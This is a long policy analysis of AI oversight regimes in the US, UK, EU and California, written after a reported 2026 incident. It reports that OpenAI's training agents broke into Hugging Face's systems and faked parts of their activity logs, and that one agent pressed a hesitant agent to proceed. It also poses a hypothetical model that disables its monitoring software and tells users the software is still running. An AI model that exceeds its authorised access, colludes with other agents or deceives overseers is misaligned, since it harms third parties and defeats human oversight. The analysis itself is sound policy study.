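A developer outside the voluntary agreements has no reason to show an American or British agency its models before release. Foreign testers therefore start testing most Chinese companies' models only when they are released, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

A recall is largely useless once people have downloaded a model's weights. Suppose a company publishes the weights on Monday, 10,000 people download them, and on Friday testers find that the model gives dangerous help with a virus. The company can delete its own copy, and Hugging Face can take down the page, but the 10,000 copies still work. Their owners can run them without the developer's filters or logs, and can train the model further to remove its refusals. The EU can order a withdrawal from its market, which would stop law-abiding businesses from offering the model but would do little to stop a criminal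 who already has a copy.

Open weights also weaken incident reporting. OpenAI could eventually trace the Medicare breach because its agents ran on its own systems. If the breach had come from an open-weight model running on someone else's systems, the developer would have had nothing to search.

Supporters of open weights can point to the Hugging Face attack. When the company's security staff asked proprietary models to help analyse the intrusion, safeguards blocked the requests, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Recalling such models would take a tool away from defenders too. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because countless open models are already available.

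Tests of closed models can still give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If leading Chinese open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as in AISI's cyber tests, an ability that testers find in a closed model in April will probably be freely available between August and November. After the July attack, OpenAI also predicted that open-source models would soon have comparable capabilities. Governments can't stop the later model, but hospitals and banks can use the delay to repair their systems. There is no such warning if a Chinese developer reaches a dangerous ability first, because there is then no earlier closed model to test.

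### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They apply particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

According to the National Law Review, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. They can be implicit, so the operator doesn't have to have written down every forbidden act. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

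This definition fits the summer's events much better than one based on harm. In a control incident the AI system causes the trouble, rather than being the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting a stranger. The agents' first unauthorised access to the internet in May would probably have counted as at least a near-miss.

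Under the guidance, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the action is treated as instructed, so it doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies if somebody has secretly trained a model to misbehave when it receives a signal. This separates misalignment from manipulation, which need different remedies. The distinction hardly matters to the owner of the damaged system, and the Mitiga co-founder calls it a blind spot.

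It is also harder to apply to a group of agents. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. If investigators treated the second agent as an adversary, the first agent's action would count as instructed. The attack as a whole would still qualify because no person or outside adversary started it. But a company could use the ambiguity to leave individual actions out of its count.

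The guidance asks operators to tell the owners of any systems their agents compromised, which partly answers the complaint that it ignores victims. It also asks them to share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and an NSA centre. It says operators should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and should work with independent auditors. NIST calls the guidance a "voluntary document", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so CAISSI and the NSA centre can receive reports but cannot require them.

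The guidance could still have some legal effect. Contributors to the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, so a victim suing a developer could ask why the developer ignored the practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The addition would extend the advice beyond laboratories to organisations that only use agents.

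### California's SB 53

California has what the federal guidance lacks, a legal duty to report, but it applies to a much narrower set of events. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin (2025). There are four kinds of incident, which Mayer Brown (2025) and other law firms describe:

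- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

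Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth kind of incident could have applied. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears to cover only evaluations of deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking. It is more likely that the attack failed the condition about catastrophic risk, though an official could reasonably have decided that 700 agents jointly attacking another company met it.

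SB 53 goes further on internal use by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. This gives a public office regular information about models that may never reach customers. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, so neither will include a risk it missed.

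The statute exempts the reports from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy. Officials may still pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, Cal OES will publish a report on the incidents it hears about, according to CalMatters (2025).

Cal OES reviews the incident reports it receives, but its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, describes a reporting portal and mentions no power to test a model. The office is building some expertise and has hired at least one researcher who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53. Still, an official who doubted a company's summary would have to ask the company or find outside help.

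The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Outsiders have little idea whether companies comply. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

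SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier draft would have required developers to have one every year, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent audits and a state register of AI auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These laws make a good audit easier to get but don't seem to require frontier developers to have one. Nine days later Newsom asked state agencies how to require independent checks, which suggests the new laws don't already do so.

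### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and places a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience inspecting companies but not testing AI models. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach. Carnegie's study says that California's SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes all three laws as similar.

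Three state offices could ask companies for the same facts in three formats, which would be a nuisance. It would be worse if each office assumed that another had the staff to understand a report. California law allows officials to pass reports to the federal government but doesn't require it. Sharing them could help, since CAISSI has the technical expertise that a state emergency office lacks.

### The case against wider mandates

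Developers run many experiments, and OpenAI says that most cheating by models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If developers had to report every shortcut, officials would receive thousands of reports and could easily miss an important one. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

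Testing during training would interfere with research much more than reporting does. A model changes throughout a training run, so a result from March may not hold in April, and an agency that wanted to test every version could slow the work a great deal. Extra precautions have already slowed research at OpenAI, which introduced strict controls after the attack "at the cost of research velocity", according to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). A large company can cope with such delays more easily than a small one, and a rival in a country without such rules wouldn't face them.

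Another objection is the need for secrecy. A useful report on how agents escaped would also explain how other agents could escape, and a full record of training would reveal a company's most valuable methods. A state office that collected both would face the same risk of theft as a federal one.

Carnegie's study describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they act too late. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, which would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That is a fair criticism of a size threshold, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models.

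Governments can best answer these objections by widening reporting first and testing later. A developer investigating a break-in has to establish the facts anyway, so a confidential summary adds little work. The report could cover what the agents did and whom they affected, without the technical steps or the training methods. A threshold such as "an agent got past another organisation's security" would exclude shortcuts but include the Hugging Face break-in and most others like it.

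In August, OpenAI itself called for something similar, asking California to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI once opposed such legislation and may have tactical reasons for supporting it now, since rules that it already meets would burden its competitors more. But it is hard to argue that the duty would cripple research when one of the largest developers proposes it.

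OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident still has a weakness, because it concerns harm to others and in late May the agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems. A duty to report both serious incidents and near-misses within 15 days could have given officials a report by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. That would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised what its team was seeing and someone in government had understood the report.

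The case for compulsory testing during training is weaker for now, because no agency has shown that it can do it well. Letting outside evaluators inspect training records and monitoring alerts would be cheaper than repeatedly testing unfinished models, and would show them the trends that preceded the July attack. Newsom's order of 18 September asked for recommendations by 16 November on outside evaluators, a kill switch and a wider range of reportable loss-of-control incidents.

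### What would show that a gap matters

OpenAI kept the internal model behind the July attack in encrypted form. AISI could run its supply-chain simulations on that model if OpenAI agreed. If the model attacked outsiders in most runs, an ordinary test would have revealed the danger, and governments would mainly need to extend such tests to models that companies don't plan to release. If it behaved well, the warning signs were probably in the training records and the company's test environment, and testing finished models earlier would achieve little.

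The 2027 report from Cal OES will be the first test of incident reporting. If it lists almost no incidents after a year in which companies disclosed dozens of break-ins and other unauthorised actions, the threshold is too high for the reports to be useful to officials. It would also help to know whether most victims detected an agent themselves or learnt of it from the developer. If most learnt from the developer, as Australia apparently did, the duty to monitor matters more than the reporting deadline.

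Open-weight models are harder to judge because nobody sees most of their use. The clearest evidence would come from investigations that identify the models used in real attacks. If criminals mostly use stolen accounts on closed services, better safeguards and monitoring by the big companies would do more good than new rules on open weights. If criminals switch to downloaded models whenever these catch up with closed ones, governments should spend less effort on recall powers and more on preparing defences in the few months before open models catch up.

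## Whether the body that tests should also decide

Wider reporting and earlier testing would give officials more warnings, but somebody would still have to decide how to respond. One body could test a model, set the limit on acceptable risk and order a stop, or different bodies could do these jobs. The EU comes closest to combining them, because its AI Office can test a model and the Commission can then restrict it. In Britain, AISI tests models, but nobody has the job of setting the limit or ordering a stop. Parliamentary committees and members of Congress have proposed several ways to divide these jobs.

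### The case for one body

The people who run a test usually understand the result better than anyone they report to. Suppose that in 40 of 500 simulated office jobs, a model switches off the software that monitors it and tells the user that the software is still running. The testers know whether the instructions were ambiguous and whether the model seemed to recognise the simulation. A separate regulator would see a summary and need its own experts to question it. These experts are scarce. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. A second agency would probably have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

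A body that can act on its own findings is also harder to ignore. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, whose tests had little effect on the June order against Anthropic. If CAISI had decided on the order itself, the decision-makers would at least have known the test results.

Dividing the work can also help companies avoid scrutiny. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted British regulators to share information and run compulsory audits to keep technology companies from "forum shopping or running one regulator against another" (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026). For example, a developer could tell the tester that only the regulator may see certain records, then tell the regulator that the tester has already checked them.

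### The case for several bodies

Science can't settle how much risk to accept. If a test finds that a model disables its monitor 8 per cent of the time, someone still has to decide whether hospitals should wait six months for a safer version. The public would bear the consequences either way, so elected politicians have a better claim to make that choice than scientists do. President Trump offered his own version of this argument in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. A president has a democratic mandate, but if the limit on acceptable risk depends on one person's judgement at the time, developers can't plan for it and voters can't check whether he applied it fairly.

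Separation also protects the tester's independence. An agency that has approved a model has a reason not to find faults in it later, and one that must defend every decision to stop a model in court may word its findings more cautiously. If AISI had also been the regulator, it would have had to decide whether to penalise itself for the July incident, which was partly its own fault.

Supporters of Britain's voluntary approach add that companies speak more openly to a body that can't punish them. Separating the tester from the regulator would preserve little of this openness if AISI passed its results to a regulator that could block a release, because a company would have almost as much reason to hide a flaw from AISI as from the regulator. AISI could keep the company's trust only by withholding some findings, and the regulator would then have to decide without them. Any system with a regulator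 therefore needs a legal right of access to models, whether or not the tester is separate.

### The Commons committee's separate regulator

The most detailed British plan is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour party, so the criticism comes largely from the government's own MPs.

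In October the committee had questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four developers, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, an association for technology lawyers, reported that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee's main objection to the present voluntary arrangement is that it doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

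The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. no definition of unacceptable harms or of risk limits;
2. no legal power to gain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, testing, internal use and containment;
5. no compulsory safety assessment before the release of a high-risk system;
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses;
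7. no power to restrict or halt development or deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights;
9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Most of these gaps would need filling whichever body made the decisions. The committee proposes splitting the work three ways. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The committee says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, what evidence supports them, how to challenge them and who acts when a company breaches them. This openness would be a clear improvement on the American framework, whose thresholds are classified.

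According to SCL, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer can't control. A significant change to a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. These powers would cover an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

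The committee acknowledges that companies in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could suspend a Californian company's service in Britain but could hardly pause a training run in California. The power over training would therefore matter mainly for work done in Britain, or as a model for an international agreement. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention, which it wants Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency.

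A more basic difficulty is that ministers may not want to set precise limits. A minister who says how much risk is acceptable will get the blame if something goes wrong within that limit, so vague wording is safer for the minister. An unelected regulator would then decide what is acceptable. Parliament could avoid this by writing a limit into law. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban any AI system whose ability to neutralise or get around human authorities could seriously damage national security. But someone would still have to measure that ability, and testers can't safely stage the situation the bill describes.

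### The government's answer so far

By early December there was no public sign that the government had formally replied to the committee, which wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The government usually has two months to respond to such reports, so its reply would be due in mid-January.

Ministers' earlier statements suggest how they may respond. In April, Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build the evidence for government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In September he told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). That wording doesn't rule out a regulator, but it commits the government to nothing. On 30 November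 Burnham promised a Cabinet committee and an international compact and asked companies to cooperate, but he did not propose a regulator.

The UK government explained its reasoning most clearly in evidence to a parliamentary committee, where its witness said that ministers had first built up public-sector expertise, especially through AISI, and could then regulate quickly where things went wrong. The witness added that static rules might not suit such a fast-moving technology. Building expertise first was sensible, because a regulator set up in 2023 would have had few people able to understand a frontier model. But a government can act quickly only if it already has the power, and passing a new law can easily take longer than a developer needs to release its next model. Parliament could give a regulator powers now and let ministers update the detailed limits later.

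### One regulator for everything

Another parliamentary committee wants a more unified system. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but none coordinates the work. It also objected that existing regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Sobel, who also chairs this committee, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* that a single AI regulator should set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

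A single regulator would make clear to companies who was responsible. However, the committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and experts on those subjects may know little about AI agents that escape from test environments. The new body would have to absorb AISI, copy it or depend on it. The last option would resemble the Commons committee's plan, except that the new body would also set policy, which the Commons committee wants to leave to ministers.

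At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and witnesses from three of them told the Joint Committee in February that they would rather have a body to coordinate their work than a single body for AI, according to Computer Weekly. They argued that AI has so many uses that specialists in each field regulate it best. This argument makes sense for a bank's lending software or an employer's recruitment tool, but it is weak for a model that disables its own monitoring, because that fault could appear in any field and no existing regulator specialises in it.

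At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines. She said that the drugs industry can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* noted that societies don't usually let drug companies decide privately whether they have tested their products enough. The comparison is a good argument for taking the final decision away from developers, but it doesn't show whether the public body that decides should also run the tests.

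In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a speaker said that AI, like early nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses, but that private companies rather than government laboratories are developing it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker thought this partly explained governments' reluctance to regulate. Private development also means that governments start with much less inside knowledge of AI than they had of nuclear technology, so an AI regulator would depend heavily on whoever tests the models.

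### The NSA's double role

In the US, the dispute over whether one body should hold both roles concerns the National Security Agency (NSA). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The order's wording is ambiguous, but if the federation reads it correctly, no outside expert could catch a mistake. The NSA could set the threshold too low or misjudge a model because of a faulty test, and never find out.

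The federation proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in cyber security and AI. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's scheme for authorising cloud services.

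The proposal deals well with technical errors. It does less to make the assessment independent, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that repeatedly contradicted the NSA would be disagreeing with its own customer's experts. The federation acknowledges that the extra step takes time. If the assessors needed ten of the 30 days, the agencies would have 20 left for everything else.

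There is also a case for letting the NSA both test models and decide which ones are "covered". Its staff know how real attackers work. Combining the roles is also less dangerous because calling a model "covered" leads only to a request for early access, but it would become a serious problem if Congress made the review compulsory or let the NSA block a release.

The order also sets no public criteria for deciding which "trusted partners" receive a powerful model early. The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This could happen without changing who tests the models, and it would help a hospital or water company know whether it could apply.

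### Private auditors and a statute for CAISSI

A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would divide the roles differently. Their Great American AI Act would require frontier companies to have a licensed private auditor, according to Transformer. CAISSI would license and oversee the auditors, and would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. The draft would authorise $100 million for the centre, slightly more than AISI's annual budget of about £66 million.

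Private auditors could expand more quickly than a government agency and pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. CAISSI could then concentrate on checking whether the auditors were competent instead of testing every model itself. The threat of losing a licence would give an auditor a reason to be honest that the White House Accord does not provide. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose work to a lenient one, and CAISSI would have to detect the leniency from outside the audits.

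The draft's main weakness is that companies would not have to follow the recommendations of the outside auditors who test their models. A developer could pay for an excellent audit, learn that its model disables the systems that monitor it, and release the model anyway.

Large developers increasingly accept outside checks. Amodei's proposed principles for AI legislation include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. OpenAI has called for independent assessments and for rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar pointed out that OpenAI can afford expensive tests much more easily than a small rival. That is a good reason to limit the testing requirement to the largest companies, as OpenAI proposes, but it is not a reason to let those companies decide alone.

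When Transformer described the draft in the summer, nobody had introduced it in Congress. Its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, and its sponsors were trying to pass other parts separately. Transformer wrote that the section on auditors might return after the November elections, which the Democrats have since won.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is much more modest. It would write CAISSI's existing role into law and authorise $20 million for it, about a quarter of AISI's budget. Lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but a House rule stops bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's spending ceiling. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should have more powers. The House Science Committee debated and amended the bill in the last week of June, and it was still awaiting passage when Transformer reported on it. Like S. 2938, it will lapse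 in January unless Congress passes it.

A statute would make it harder for a White House to close or neglect the centre, and could help it recruit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". But under the bill, developers could still refuse to be tested, and nobody would be appointed to decide what to do about the results or required to act on them.

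### One model under each design

The model that switches off its monitoring is a good test of these proposals. Suppose it is no better at hacking or biology than models already on sale, so it passes the usual capability tests. Its developer wants to release it next week and argues that it misbehaved only because it recognised the simulation.

| Design | Who would learn of the problem | Who would judge it | Who could stop the release |
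|---|---|---|---|
| AISI today | AISI, if the developer offers the model | The developer | The developer |
| Commons committee's plan | AISI or independent evaluators | The regulator, using limits set by ministers | The regulator |
| Single AI regulator | The regulator, if it can test for tendencies | The regulator | The regulator |
| Executive Order 14409, with or without outside assessors | Probably only the developer | The developer | The developer |
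| Great American AI Act | The licensed auditor, if the audit covers tendencies | The developer | The developer |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISSI, if the developer offers the model | The developer | The developer |
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the AI Office through the model report | The AI Office | The Commission, probably only after release |

The American executive order would fail at the first step because this model's hacking skills would not make it a covered model, and the federation's outside assessors would only confirm that result. The White House could still ask for a delay or use export controls, as it did in June, but only if it learned of the problem. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department find the problem and recommend a remedy, but not block the release.

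An auditor under the Great American AI Act would have to check carefully for models that go outside a task's rules. AISI's research suggests that this behaviour may become harder to detect as models become more capable, according to Mondaq. If the law required only that a company have an auditor, the company could easily comply with an audit that checked only for dangerous skills. CAISSI could prevent this by requiring propensity tests for every licence.

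The Commons committee's plan would work much better if ministers set a limit on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. If the limits covered only weapons and hacking, the regulator would have an alarming report but no clear reason to act. Ministers might say that a model must not disable its monitoring in more than one in 1,000 tasks. This model, at 8 per cent, would fail. But a developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a single failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a better model met the limit, and even that would be weak evidence if the model recognised the tests.

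The single regulator could probably decide fastest, because its own testers could judge whether the developer's excuse was plausible. It would be less trustworthy if it had recently approved an earlier model with the same fault.

As a compromise, AISI's finding could automatically start a short pause, perhaps for 14 days. During that time the developer could repeat the test in a more convincing setting, and a separate regulator would decide, with published reasons, whether to extend the pause. AISI would not choose how much risk the public should accept, but nobody could ignore its finding. Companies would become warier of AISI, so Parliament would have to give it a right of access at the same time.
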